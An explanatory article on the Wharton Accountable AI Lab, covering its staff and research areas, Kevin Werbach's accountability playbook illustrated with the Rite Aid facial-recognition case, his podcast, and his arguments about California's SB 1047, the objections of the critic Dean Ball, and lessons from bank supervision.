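# The Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania

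## What is the Lab, and where does it sit within Wharton and Penn?

The Wharton Accountable AI Lab is a research group at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in Philadelphia. Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies and business ethics, has led it since it opened in January 2025, and now does so with Rory Van Loo, a legal scholar who works on consumer regulation. The Lab studies how companies should control the AI systems they build or buy, what governments should require of them, and who should be held responsible when a system causes harm. Its researchers come mostly from law, ethics and management, and building AI models is not among its research areas.

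The Wharton Accountable AI Lab lists three such areas. AI governance is how an organization controls its own AI, through measures such as standards, audits and codes of conduct. A bank does this when it tests whether its loan-scoring model rejects women more often than men with similar finances, and records who approved the model. AI regulation covers the statutes, agency rules and court decisions worldwide that bind companies. The Lab has analyzed one of these for business readers, California's SB 53, a 2025 statute aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. AI ethics covers moral questions that remain open even where no rule applies, such as whether an AI system could ever count as a person, or how to divide responsibility when a doctor follows a diagnostic program's bad advice and nobody meant any harm.

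Under these headings the Lab names more specific problems, including bias, privacy, intellectual property, misinformation and manipulation. It covers both generative AI, which produces text or images, and the older kind of machine learning that sorts and predicts. Since its launch, the Lab has dropped risk assessment from its list of problems and added job displacement. Neither version of the list includes catastrophic risk, although the Lab has written about SB 53 and one of its affiliates works on AI safety.

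### The founding date

The Lab launched in January 2025, although some lists date it to 2024. It belongs to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which called it its "newest research lab" in an undated announcement. In The Philadelphia Citizen's *Is There Such A Thing As Accountable AI?*, the journalist Malcolm Burnley wrote that Wharton had launched the Lab in January. He mentioned the same month in a question to Werbach, who did not correct him. The podcast version of that interview came out on February 12, 2025, according to Metacast's *What is "accountable" AI?* (2025). Wharton's own business publication had released an interview about the new Lab on February 7, according to Metacast's *Why Accountability Matters in AI Development and Governance* (2025). Neither the announcement nor the Citizen interview gives the exact day of the launch.

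As further evidence, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *2024 Year in Review* does not list the Accountable AI Lab in its section on what was new that year. The section includes an advisory board, the Generative AI Labs and a data science competition for high school students.

The wrong year probably has two origins. Wharton launched the Initiative itself in May 2024, and Ethier (2024) reported in *Why Wharton Is Going All-In On AI* that the school was already promising research on AI's "ethical and accountability impact". Werbach had also been using the phrase "accountable AI" before the Lab existed. His podcast and an executive course of that name were already running when the Lab opened, and he had taught the subject since 2016.

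### Werbach's route to AI

Werbach trained as a lawyer at Harvard and in the 1990s joined the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and broadcasting networks, where he was part of a small group working out what the government should do about the internet. He told Knowledge at Wharton, which published the February 7 interview, that when he wrote a policy paper on the subject, fewer than 50 million people worldwide were online, most of them dialing in to America Online. The legal questions were already visible. He has since tried to identify such questions early in other technologies, first broadband, then gamification (the use of game techniques to motivate people), then blockchain (the shared digital ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies).

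The Lab follows the same reasoning. Werbach holds that the time to work on law and governance is while a technology is still uncertain, before business models become established around it. He gives Facebook as a cautionary example. He told The Philadelphia Citizen that nobody could have been expected to foresee its influence in 2005, but that later, as that influence was becoming evident, "we didn't move fast enough". His own record also suggests a limit to this approach. He entered the blockchain field early too, and in the February interview he conceded that people still understand it poorly.

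Kevin Werbach came to Wharton in 2004. A July 2026 Wharton School profile introduces him as the new vice dean of its MBA Program for Executives, which is for people who study while holding senior jobs. His Wharton faculty profile, *Kevin Werbach*, still listed him in late 2026 as chair of the legal studies and business ethics department and as director of both the Lab and the Blockchain and Digital Asset Project. Because he has so much to run, the arrival of a second leader matters more than it otherwise would.

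### Who works there

In 2025 the Wharton Accountable AI Lab named Werbach as its only faculty lead. By August 2026 Van Loo had joined Wharton from Boston University School of Law and become co-lead. He studies how technology disrupts the usual ways of regulating consumer businesses. According to his Wharton faculty profile, *Rory Van Loo*, he was the 14th most cited legal scholar of 2024 for recent work. Before becoming an academic, he was on the team that set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices lenders and other financial firms. Werbach had also worked at a regulator.

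The Lab's permanent staff is small, with two people listed as its team. One is Traci Doyle, the Initiative's senior associate director of strategic initiatives, and the other is Bhargavi Ganesh, a postdoctoral researcher. In *About Me*, Ganesh describes her doctorate at the University of Edinburgh on the tradeoffs between top-down and bottom-up approaches to AI governance, given how hard it is to assign responsibility for what AI systems do. She leads several projects at the Lab and is developing ways to teach AI ethics, law and policy together, according to *Dr. Bhargavi Ganesh, PhD*, a biography on the site of MMI, a credit-counseling organization. During her doctorate she advised the UK government and the US AI Safety Institute.

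The Lab also has two fellows, Jon Iwry and Radha Iyengar Plumb. Plumb, the senior fellow, was the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and before that held research and policy posts at Google and Facebook. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *WAIAI Welcomes New Appointments for 2025-2026 Academic Year* lists her current job as a vice president at IBM. Senior fellows advise the center that appoints them, collaborate on its research and mentor students. Plumb advises the Lab as someone who has run AI adoption in a very large organization and who also works for a company that sells AI.

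The affiliated faculty are a different group. They hold posts elsewhere in Wharton or Penn, and the Lab associates itself with their expertise.

| Affiliate | Post at Penn | Specialty |
|---|---|---|
| Hamsa Bastani | Wharton, operations and statistics | Algorithmic bias, social impact of AI |
| Cary Coglianese | Law and political science; director, Penn Program on Regulation | AI governance |
| Peter Conti-Brown | Wharton, financial regulation | Financial regulatory models applied to AI safety |
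| Michael Horowitz | Director, Perry World House | AI governance and national security |
| Danaë Metaxa | Engineering, computer science | Algorithmic auditing |
| Amy Sepinwall | Wharton, legal studies and business ethics | AI personhood |
| Sonny Tambe | Wharton, operations; co-director, AI at Wharton | Algorithmic bias and explainability |

In an algorithmic audit, a researcher tests a system from outside, for example by submitting résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Metaxa has written a book on the subject, *Auditing AI*, and runs a separate lab in the engineering school. Scheffler (2026) presented that lab to Penn readers in *Opening AI's black box*. Explainability concerns whether anyone can give a usable account of why a model produced a given output. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), Conti-Brown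 explained how two banking practices, continuing supervision and stress tests, might help manage the risks of powerful AI companies.

Metaxa and Conti-Brown would presumably be doing the same research if the Lab did not exist, so not all of this work should be counted as the Lab's output. The affiliations give the Lab people to call on for events and advice, and they show outsiders who at Penn works on what. The Lab's core is narrower, and much of it is in the legal studies and business ethics department, which includes Werbach, Van Loo and Ganesh as well as the affiliates Conti-Brown and Sepinwall.

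### Within the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative

The Initiative grew out of Analytics at Wharton, a group of data science programs. In August 2023 that group set up a program called AI at Wharton, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *New ‘AI at Wharton’ initiative aims to explore and research AI applications* reported. Nine months later the school relaunched the whole group with AI in its name. Eric Bradlow, a marketing professor and vice dean, leads the Initiative. According to Ethier, it began with a fund for faculty research on AI and business, a fund for bringing AI into teaching, and a plan to give every full-time and executive MBA student a ChatGPT Enterprise license. Ethier called the license plan the first such collaboration between a business school and OpenAI. The Lab's parent body was therefore promoting the use of AI from the start and had a commercial AI developer as a supplier.

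The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Centers & Labs* lists the Lab among seven units. Another, the Wharton Generative AI Labs, led by Ethan and Lilach Mollick, builds prototypes and runs experiments on how AI behaves. In one project in its *Research and Insights* (2024, since updated), researchers ran about 26,000 tests of AI shopping agents. The agents made consistent recommendations when they saw only the product page, and the researchers then added other influences to test how stable those choices were. A scholar at the Accountable AI Lab would more likely ask whether the shopper, the store or the developer bears the loss when such an agent buys the wrong thing, and what checks the store should have run beforehand.

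Wharton Human-AI Research is closer to the Lab in subject. It studies how people and AI work together and how that affects companies, consumers and society, so a study of how employees rely on an AI adviser could plausibly come from either group. Human-AI Research emphasizes the effects of the collaboration, while the Lab's stated concern is with rules and responsibility. The Forensic Analytics Lab shares the Lab's interest in wrongdoing but uses technology to detect it, applying data analysis to catch insider trading and other white-collar crime.

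These boundaries are loose. Bastani is an affiliate of the Lab and leads the Healthcare Analytics Lab, and Tambe co-directs AI at Wharton. Soon after the launch, Werbach said he was interested in exploring collaboration with the other units, which suggests that the Initiative had not designed the Lab around joint projects.

### Across the university

The Lab's links outside Wharton are mainly through people and shared events. The law school is the most natural partner. Coglianese teaches there and directs the Penn Program on Regulation, which studies how governments make and enforce rules. The program included Werbach in a 2026 webinar on federal AI policy. Metaxa links the Lab to engineering. Horowitz directs Perry World House, Penn's center for global affairs, and Plumb is a visiting fellow there. Co-sponsors of the Lab's *Penn AI Governance Workshop* in April 2025 included Perry World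 House, the engineering school and the law school's Center for Technology, Innovation & Competition.

Penn AI sits above these as a university-wide effort to connect AI researchers in all 12 schools. Five professors form its council, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Introducing the Penn AI Council* (2024). They advise the university's leaders, coordinate research across schools and are planning a shared computing center. Bradlow holds Wharton's seat. The other members come from medicine, engineering, physics and communication, and none comes from the law school. The Lab has no seat, so its formal route to the council is through Bradlow, as head of the Initiative.

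### Plans at launch, and money

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Werbach said the Lab's first task was to find out what companies actually do about AI governance. He said most of the firms he spoke to were struggling with it and did not know how others handled it. Even the big technology companies, which had spent heavily, wanted evidence about which mechanisms worked. He declined to promise a set of best practices. Companies that develop models, large enterprises that buy finished systems, and startups all face different problems. These aims are more modest than those in the launch announcement, where Werbach said the Lab provided "the tools and insights organizations need". The interview is a better guide to what a new group with few staff could do.

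He was more specific about methods in an interview with The Philadelphia Citizen. The Lab would conduct surveys and interviews and publish reports on the state of practice. It would also bring people from different companies together, through events or perhaps a formal advisory board. Those conversations were only beginning. Burnley asked how the Lab would work with companies that regard such information as proprietary. In the published answer, he talked mainly about how much executives want to learn from one another. He did not explain how the Lab would get them to disclose their own failures, which is the harder part of any such survey. As of August 2026 the Lab listed no advisory board of its own, though the Initiative has one made up of business leaders.

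The Lab names no donors and does not disclose its budget or whether it draws on the Initiative's research fund. It invites companies and AI labs to become partners and directs them to the Initiative's officer for corporate and donor engagement. The Lab has a sound research reason to want partners, since nobody can study how a company governs its AI without the company's help. But AI developers also have a direct stake in what the Lab's scholars conclude about regulation and liability, and the invitation includes no terms on who may see, delay or veto the findings.

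## What does accountable AI ask of a company, and how is it taught?

Werbach opens Responsibility in Business, a required MBA course, by asking students what "responsibility" means. Someone usually answers that it means being responsible. He writes in his essay *What is Accountable AI?* that the discussion ends up at accountability, which means that you have obligations to others, someone can evaluate whether you met them, and failure may have consequences.

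A company that says its hiring software treats applicants fairly has only stated an obligation. To be accountable in Werbach's sense, it also needs someone who can check the software's results, and bad results must have consequences for the company or one of its managers. Werbach counts the "little voice in your head" as a form of accountability, along with a supervisor's guidance, workplace rules and legal penalties. This broad definition suits a business school, where most of the decisions discussed never reach a court. It also makes the standard easy to meet, since a company whose only check is an engineer's conscience could arguably pass.

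### Why "accountable"

Werbach chose "accountable" over several other words when he named the Lab. He told The Philadelphia Citizen that he values ethics, but that nobody believes a company should be unethical, so the word leaves the hard questions unanswered. He thinks "responsible" has a similar weakness, because responsibility without accountability becomes either a set of principles with no force or a compliance routine too rigid for real situations. The European Union adopted "trustworthy" when it began work on AI rules in 2018. Werbach doesn't object to trustworthiness as a value, but he wants a word for the practices that put such values into effect. He also likes that "accountability" has "counting" in it, which encourages managers to think about measurement.

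He concedes that a business can claim to be accountable without meaning it, and that the same goes for claims to be ethical or trustworthy. But he argues that aiming for accountability at least brings constraints and tradeoffs into the open. That is a modest defense of the label. The definition behind it is more useful, because an outsider can ask a company whom it has obligations to, who checks that it meets them, and what happened the last time it didn't.

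### Rite Aid and the six-step playbook

Werbach has turned accountable AI into advice for companies more than once. *Elements of Accountable AI*, published in his newsletter in February 2024, covers six concerns for any organization that develops or deploys AI. Wharton Executive Education's *Operationalize AI Accountability* (2025) sets out six steps and is part of a series of tools that managers can supposedly start using within 15 minutes.

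The Rite Aid case, which Werbach cites, is a good test of the steps. In December 2023 the drugstore chain settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, by accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the technology had falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color. The FTC charged that the company had used it in hundreds of stores without reasonable procedures to prevent harm.

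The system compared shoppers with a database of people whom Rite Aid suspected of crimes in its stores. The database held tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality ones from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use*. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

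Another retailer considering the same purchase would begin with Werbach's first step, which is to write down what the system is for and what it must never do. He gives the example of a ban on facial recognition in sensitive contexts. A chain that fills prescriptions could reasonably decide that its stores are a sensitive context and drop the project.

If it goes on, a board with members from legal, risk, ethics and operations reviews the plan, so that the data scientists do not decide alone. One question for the board is where to put the cameras. Rite Aid used the technology disproportionately in stores in plurality non-white neighborhoods (Winters, 2024, *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*), a problem that a lawyer is more likely than an engineer to see.

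The retailer then names a person or team who is accountable for the system's effects and has the authority to act on complaints as they come in. A cashier who sees a guard stop the wrong customer needs to know whom to call, and the person who answers should be able to switch the system off.

Werbach also wants explainability, meaning that companies should use models they can explain to people who are not experts. In this case, guards would at least need to understand that an alert signals a resemblance between two photographs, which may be blurred, and does not prove identity. His general rule is that "if a decision can't be explained, it can't be trusted." This is hard to reconcile with his comment to Knowledge at Wharton some months earlier that explaining generative AI is an area of advanced research. Taken literally, the rule would keep companies from relying on a chatbot for almost any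 decision that matters.

Skipping the fifth step, testing for bias and harm, caused most of the damage at Rite Aid. Winters writes that the company ran its systems between 2012 and 2020 without assessing their accuracy or bias. A made-up example shows why this matters so much for detecting shoplifters. Suppose 1,000 people enter a store in a day and one of them is in the database. The system recognizes that person 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On an average day it produces about ten false alerts and 0.9 correct ones, so roughly eleven in twelve alerts flag an innocent customer. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the product as 99 percent accurate. If the false-alert rate is 2 percent for one group of shoppers and 0.5 percent for another, members of the first group are four times as likely to have a guard follow them by mistake.

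Last, the retailer keeps records of how it trained, tested, deployed and updated the system, and continues to evaluate it. For this purchase, the most valuable record would be what happened after each alert, because without it nobody can work out the real error rate.

*From Oversight to Advantage*, by Werbach and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, suggests starting even earlier, with an inventory of every AI system in the business, including tools that employees use unofficially. This makes sense, since no one can answer for a system that management does not know about.

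The playbook gives little role to anyone outside the company. The board, the responsible person and the auditors can all be employees, and outsiders receive "high-level information". No step provides for telling a customer about a false match or making amends, although Werbach elsewhere includes redress in his account of accountable AI. In the Rite Aid case the outside check was the FTC, which announced its settlement about three years after the company stopped using the system. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* describes an order requiring the company to put comprehensive safeguards around any automated system that uses biometric data to track customers or flag them as security risks, and to stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. These duties resemble the playbook's, but a regulator can enforce them.

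The playbook also presents three companies as examples. JPMorgan's head of AI policy reports to the chief executive, and more than 20 people work on responsible AI within its model risk group. Salesforce has had an office for ethical technology since 2018, with ethicists, policy experts and engineers. Mastercard has an AI governance council and works with Mila, a Quebec research institute, on bias testing. These examples describe staff and structure, and the playbook has no figures on whether the companies' customers suffer fewer AI errors than their rivals' customers.

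### Does governance pay?

Werbach makes a commercial argument for accountable AI as well as a moral one. In Wharton@Work's *The Business Case for Proactive AI Governance* (2025), he gives three reasons to act early. First, companies in regulated industries already have rules that apply to AI. For instance, a hospital group that wants to train a language model on patient records can find at least some of the rules in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Second, a biased model or a chatbot that yells at a customer can embarrass a company. Third, Werbach says regulators will go after the bottom quartile of companies, so a company should be able to show them a program, even an imperfect one.

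The joke is good advice for a single company but a poor argument for governance in general. Some companies will always be in the bottom quartile, however careful everyone becomes, and a company can stay out of it while its own systems remain unsafe. The argument also depends on whether regulators will act. Werbach predicted an AI "regulatory tidal wave" in the same article that reported the withdrawal of federal AI rules, and the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has since reported that EU lawmakers agreed to delay several major deadlines for high-risk systems. The Rite Aid case supports him better, because the FTC acted under existing laws.

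Werbach's essay *Why Accountable AI*, the fullest source of data, gives five reasons for companies to practice accountable AI. The first is that it is the right thing to do. He deliberately offers no statistics for that one, and relies largely on surveys for the others. In a 2022 poll by DataRobot, an AI software company, more than a third of respondents said their firm had already had an incident of AI bias. Of those, 62 percent reported losing revenue and 61 percent losing customers. KPMG found in 2023 that 84 percent of respondents expected independent audits of AI models to become mandatory within four years, while 18 percent thought they had the in-house expertise to audit their own.

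These numbers are fair evidence that AI failures are expensive and that companies feel unready, but they do not show that governance programs prevent the failures. Showing that would require comparing incidents and costs at similar companies with and without such programs, or at the same companies before and after adopting one. None of the surveys Werbach cites does this. In one of them, a 2023 survey of marketing leaders, three quarters said their firms had delayed projects over ethical concerns. Werbach takes this as a reason to invest in accountability so that projects can go ahead. A skeptical executive might draw the opposite conclusion, that ethical review caused the delays.

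The figures on trust have a similar gap. Wharton@Work reports that trust in AI companies fell over five years from 61 to 53 percent worldwide and from 50 to 35 percent in the United States. (The worldwide figures also appeared in the Wharton Executive Education (2024) version of the article, so they don't reflect any change in the year between the two versions.) Wharton@Work also cites a Gallup finding that almost two thirds of consumers do not realize that products they use contain AI. Customers who don't know a product contains AI can hardly reward a company for governing it well, though they may punish the company for a public failure.

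Wharton@Work also cites the share of large US companies that discuss AI risks in their annual reports (60 percent in one study) as a sign that business is moving toward accountability. But a company can disclose a risk to investors without doing anything about it.

Wharton's *Accountable AI*, a webinar led by Werbach, presents governance as a way to speed up AI adoption by building trust. But in the Initiative's own article, Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, which sells technology and advice to boards, said that many directors see AI mainly as a risk because that feels safer, and that this can create paralysis. The Initiative concluded that a company that thinks only about governance may avoid trouble and still fall behind its competitors. The claim that governance is good for business is plausible but still mostly untested. Those making it at Wharton also have a commercial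 interest in it, since the business case article ends by promoting an executive course.

### The courses

Werbach has taught his course since 2016. It began as an MBA class on big data and responsibility and is now called Accountable AI. In fall 2026 the Wharton School offered it under two numbers with the same description, LGST 2420 for undergraduates and LGST 6420 for MBA students. Students study how AI systems fail, who has to answer for the failure, and "what evidence makes answering possible." That last topic corresponds to evaluation, the middle part of Werbach's definition and the one companies find easiest to leave out. In a case like Rite Aid's, a manager without accuracy tests would have little evidence to offer. Werbach has also taught a class on AI to Wharton's executive MBA students during Block Week, the school's concentrated course format.

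Managers can take Strategies for Accountable AI, a live online program with Werbach as academic director. Wharton (2024) announced it in April 2024 and scheduled the first run for October to December. The fall 2026 session ran from September 25 to November 20 and cost $8,000, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Strategies for Accountable AI*. It had a welcome session and eight weekly Friday classes, each an hour and a half long, for a total of 13.5 hours of live teaching. Participants also had weekly work to complete in their own time. The next session begins on March 3, 2027, at the same price.

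The program covers accuracy, risk, transparency and privacy, and its teachers come from management, marketing, law, technology and analytics. Wharton Executive Education promises that participants will learn to anticipate the legal, ethical and business controversies AI may cause. The Lab now advertises the program alongside the podcast.

### The podcast

Werbach launched his interview show, *The Road to Accountable AI*, on April 18, 2024. By early June 2026 it was in its fifth season and had 70 episodes, about 40 hours in total, according to the listing for Werbach's *The Road to Accountable AI* (2024). A typical episode lasts 35 minutes, and new ones came out weekly that spring. The guests include government officials, academics and corporate heads of AI governance. Quite a few run companies that sell audits, compliance software or insurance for AI, so they have a commercial interest in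 saying that businesses need more governance.

Caroline Louveaux, who is in charge of privacy and AI responsibility at Mastercard, told Werbach in October 2025 that the company had built its AI governance out of older privacy practices, well before the current AI boom. Mastercard automates the assessment of low-risk uses so its governance council can concentrate on the harder ones, which now include AI agents that can start a payment by themselves.

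Two weeks later Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics consultant and researcher, said that in her experience companies often know what they should do but fail to do it. They put ethics in a separate team with little power or money, and their engineers have no incentive to raise concerns. She criticized frameworks that prescribe a company's structures but ignore how its people behave. Her criticism applies quite directly to a six-step playbook. Werbach asks that the responsible team have real authority, but writing this in a document doesn't give the team authority if product managers outrank it.

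Trey Causey, the former head of responsible AI at the job site Indeed, told Werbach that such teams also stay weak because nobody notices when they succeed and nothing happens, while everyone sees their failures. He also thought that companies had given them an impossibly broad mandate. He recommends that the teams have technical skills, so they can build solutions and earn engineers' respect. Dotan would rather spread the work among all employees than strengthen a specialist unit. Mastercard may have less of this problem than most companies because its payments business depends on trust and it already had well-respected privacy staff. If so, an ordinary retailer would find its example hard to copy.

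Other guests disagreed about what governments should require. Alexandru Voica, head of corporate affairs and policy at Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video, objected to the EU AI Act because it regulates how companies build AI systems instead of the harm the systems do. The Act places extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and Voica pointed out that smaller models below such thresholds can now match frontier ones. He preferred the British approach of outlawing specific harms, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had told Werbach a month earlier that regulators need to regulate the design of models as well as their use. Thresholds may well be crude, as Voica says, but a law against a harmful outcome generally takes effect after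 someone has suffered it, which is a serious drawback if the harm is very large.

Voica argued that companies should submit to independent audits under international standards instead of publishing essays about their values. He also admitted that Synthesia had lost some business because of its safeguards, which include screening every video before producing it, though he considers trust essential for selling to large companies. His account covers only one firm, but it is more candid about the commercial cost of governance than most of Wharton's own material.

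Walter Haydock, whose firm StackAware helps companies manage AI risk, told Werbach in April 2026 that AI audits were still roughly 90 percent manual. He wants companies to estimate the dollar cost of a failure instead of rating risks by color, so that insurers could eventually price the risk.

Helen Toner appeared in September 2024 to discuss AI safety with Werbach. She had been on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when it tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and they discussed the lessons of that attempt. The case is awkward for any theory of accountability because the board had the formal power to judge and dismiss Altman, yet he kept the job. They also talked about structures for auditing and approving AI systems and about the government's role.

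Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, came on two months later. He argued that AI companies should disclose the numbers they actually use to run their products, such as how they measure and increase the time people spend with a chatbot, the way public companies report their finances under common accounting standards. Regulators and courts could then see whether a company had knowingly increased a risky number. He cited Facebook in Myanmar to show why written policies are not enough. The company had rules against hate speech there, but its systems could not handle the local language.

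## What rules for AI does Werbach favor?

Five months before the Lab opened, Werbach (2024) wrote *SB 1047* in his own newsletter and divided AI regulation into two categories. They are AI safety, which deals with catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, and AI governance, which deals with the ordinary risks that anyone who builds or uses AI should identify, measure and manage. His views on regulation are personal and do not represent the Lab's position.

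He argued that governments need both kinds of rule. A drugstore that buys facial recognition to catch shoplifters doesn't need to worry that its cameras will help someone make a bioweapon, but it should reduce discriminatory errors and face consequences if it doesn't. The tests it would run for such errors, such as comparing false alerts across racial groups, would not protect against a frontier model that could help make a bioweapon. Werbach noted that industry and many researchers had talked mostly about catastrophe, while most regulation of the previous five years had concerned governance. The EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI contained only limited disclosure duties for the strongest models.

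A single product can involve both categories. If a hospital's chatbot runs on a frontier model, its safety depends partly on the model's developer and partly on the hospital. Werbach expected the division of duties between such developers and their customers to be a central question for years, regardless of what happened to the California bill that prompted his post.

### What SB 1047 would have required

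Werbach described SB 1047 as the world's first major AI safety legislation. It covered developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then deployed. The bill addressed harms of $500 million or more.

Kohler and Klaus (2024) explain in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that a developer would have had to publish and follow a written safety protocol. It would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Other requirements included a way to shut down models under the developer's control, an annual outside audit and an annual statement of compliance. The state attorney general could have acted against companies that did not comply.

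Critics at first persuaded Werbach that the bill was unnecessary, too vague and a threat to American AI development. He changed his mind after reading it and following the amendments that its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted over the summer.

| Original provision | After the amendments, in Werbach's account |
|---|---|
| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", the usual negligence standard |
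| Threshold that ignored falling training costs | $100 million minimum training cost, adjustable over time |
| Shutdown duty that open-model developers could not meet | Only copies the developer still controls |
| Duties for users of open models | Only users who spend $10 million modifying one |
| New Frontier Model Division in state government | Gone |
| Possible perjury charges over safety filings | Gone |
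| Cloud computing disclosures that duplicated federal rules | Gone |
| Penalties for weak safety plans even without harm | Gone |

### His defense of the bill

Werbach suspected that fears of an AI catastrophe would prove overblown, but he thought the possible losses were large enough, and the future uncertain enough, to justify reasonable precautions. As a hypothetical example, a 1 percent chance of a $500 million disaster is an expected loss of $5 million, a twentieth of the minimum training cost. Safety work that removed the risk for less than $5 million would be worth doing even though the disaster would probably never happen. But nobody knew whether the real chance was 1 percent or a thousandth of that.

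One of the objections he found most compelling came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton. They argue that a model is not safe or unsafe in itself, because safety depends on the system in which someone deploys it. The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. Werbach agreed that this limits what model developers can achieve but said it doesn't excuse them from trying. He added that a state can oversee a few rich developers far more easily than countless systems around the world. He was more worried about the EU AI Act, which makes detailed demands on anyone who builds or deploys a "high risk" system.

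Werbach asked people who said the bill would chill innovation or ban open models which clause would do so. Narayanan had also pointed out that no developer can be certain a model will never enable critical harm. Werbach answered that the amended bill required reasonable care, not certainty. Reasonable care means the precautions one would expect of a normal company in the same position.

A week later, in the second part of *SB 1047*, Werbach (2024) turned to the bill's side effects. He conceded that large developers could not be sure what counted as compliance, since the bill told them to follow "all covered guidance" in a field where guidance keeps changing. But these companies were already spending billions a year on models and had invested heavily in alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. He did not believe regulation would make them abandon a race they considered vital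 to their businesses, just as European penalties had not made social media platforms give up business models that invaded privacy. That comparison is awkward for him, because if heavy penalties left the platforms' conduct largely unchanged, California's might not have made AI developers much safer either.

On competition with China, Werbach pointed out that Chinese regulators already required extensive testing of large language models before deployment. He thought they were more likely to copy SB 1047 than to exploit it. This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese developers work without rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules cost companies in the two countries about the same.

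Werbach's answer about startups was mostly that few of them spend $100 million training a model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that others can run and alter them, were a harder case. He wants such models to exist because he thinks they keep power from concentrating in a few labs and bring more people into safety work. He accepted Meta's arguments for them, while noting that the company wasn't acting out of altruism. The amended bill would not have required Meta to shut down copies running on other people's computers, and it would have imposed duties on someone who modified Meta's model only after that person had spent $10 million.

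### Dean Ball's objections

The policy writer Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 from the day its text came out, and he still opposed it after the amendments. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers liable for any major harm done with a computer. He wrote that everyone knows the industry would be worse today under such a law. His detailed criticisms are better than this analogy, which is exaggerated because SB 1047 dealt with very large harms and required reasonable care.

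Werbach listed the Frontier Model Division as gone. Ball found that most of its important functions had moved to a Board of Frontier Models inside another state agency. The board could issue guidelines that would probably work as rules, whatever their legal status. Werbach's one-word verdict was too quick, and Ball was right to treat this as more than a change of name.

Ball also had the stronger argument about open models. He read the bill as requiring developers to take reasonable care that versions altered by others did not create an unreasonable risk. If someone spent $50,000 retraining an open model to help with cyberattacks, they would be far below the $10 million threshold, so the legal question would again be whether the original developer had done enough to prevent it. The narrower shutdown clause, which Werbach relied on, doesn't resolve this problem. Ball added that making a model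 harder to misuse might also make it perform worse, and the bill gave no guidance on that tradeoff.

The arguments about vagueness are more evenly matched. The critical harms included giving "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure, and Ball observed that users could trick nearly any model of the time into providing something like that. Courts would have to decide what "precise" meant. He feared that developers would end up liable for almost any disaster, however careful they had been, because a good safety plan was only one of many things a jury could consider. But Kohler and Klaus point out that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary tort law, the body of law on civil wrongs. Without the bill, they face much the same uncertain standard with less guidance on how to meet it. Ball's remaining objection is that juries judge carelessness by comparison with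 normal practice, which hardly exists among a handful of companies in a new field.

He also thought California was the wrong government for the job. Testing for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can involve classified information, and the bill would have required developers to give the attorney general their unredacted safety plans. Werbach doesn't answer this objection in his two posts.

Ball and Werbach disagreed most deeply about how much evidence a policy needs. Ball wanted policy to respond to known facts, and held that so large a change needed strong proof that it was necessary. Werbach was willing to act on a serious possibility. Ball's rule suits harms that start small and leave time for correction, but is poorly suited to a first incident that costs $500 million. Ball partly conceded this, writing that if models did become that dangerous, something like the amended bill would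 be among the lightest remedies available.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He endorsed its safety aims but said California needed a different approach. Werbach had warned that if this bill failed, it was hard to see another gaining enough support. His warning proved too pessimistic, since California enacted SB 53 the following year.

### Lessons from bank supervision

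Werbach's next large project on regulation was a series with his colleague Peter Conti-Brown on what AI policymakers could learn from finance. It appeared in Conti-Brown's newsletter, and Werbach also ran it in his own in March 2025. The first part introduced the question, the second gave a history of AI risk management, and the third surveyed AI law as of about November 2024.

Bank examiners look at a bank's books and controls while it is operating, tell managers privately what worries them, and come back to see whether anyone fixed it. Regulators in other fields usually write a rule and penalize whoever breaks it, but bank examiners can object to a risky loan portfolio even if no rule forbids it. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as risk management that government and private banks share, with government unable to give up control of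 whatever risk remains. There is a permanent argument over how much to leave to fixed rules and how much to officials' discretion.

The obvious appeal of this approach for AI is the discretion it gives examiners. If Ball was right that settled safety standards did not exist, a statute requiring companies to follow them would be hard to apply. An examiner at an AI developer could instead read the latest internal test results, notice that a new model's safeguards fail in long conversations, and press for a repair before release. Stress tests might also work for AI. Banks estimate their losses in a hypothetical severe recession, and a developer could similarly show what would happen if thieves stole its model or thousands of users tried to misuse it at once.

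The same flexibility would alarm Ball, who complained of unpredictable rule by bureaucrats. Bank supervision would also be difficult to apply to AI developers. Banks need government permission to operate, and they benefit from deposit insurance. This gives examiners considerable power over them and taxpayers a direct interest in their health. Most AI developers have no comparable arrangement. Examiners can also draw on long records of failed loans, but nobody has such a record of AI catastrophes.

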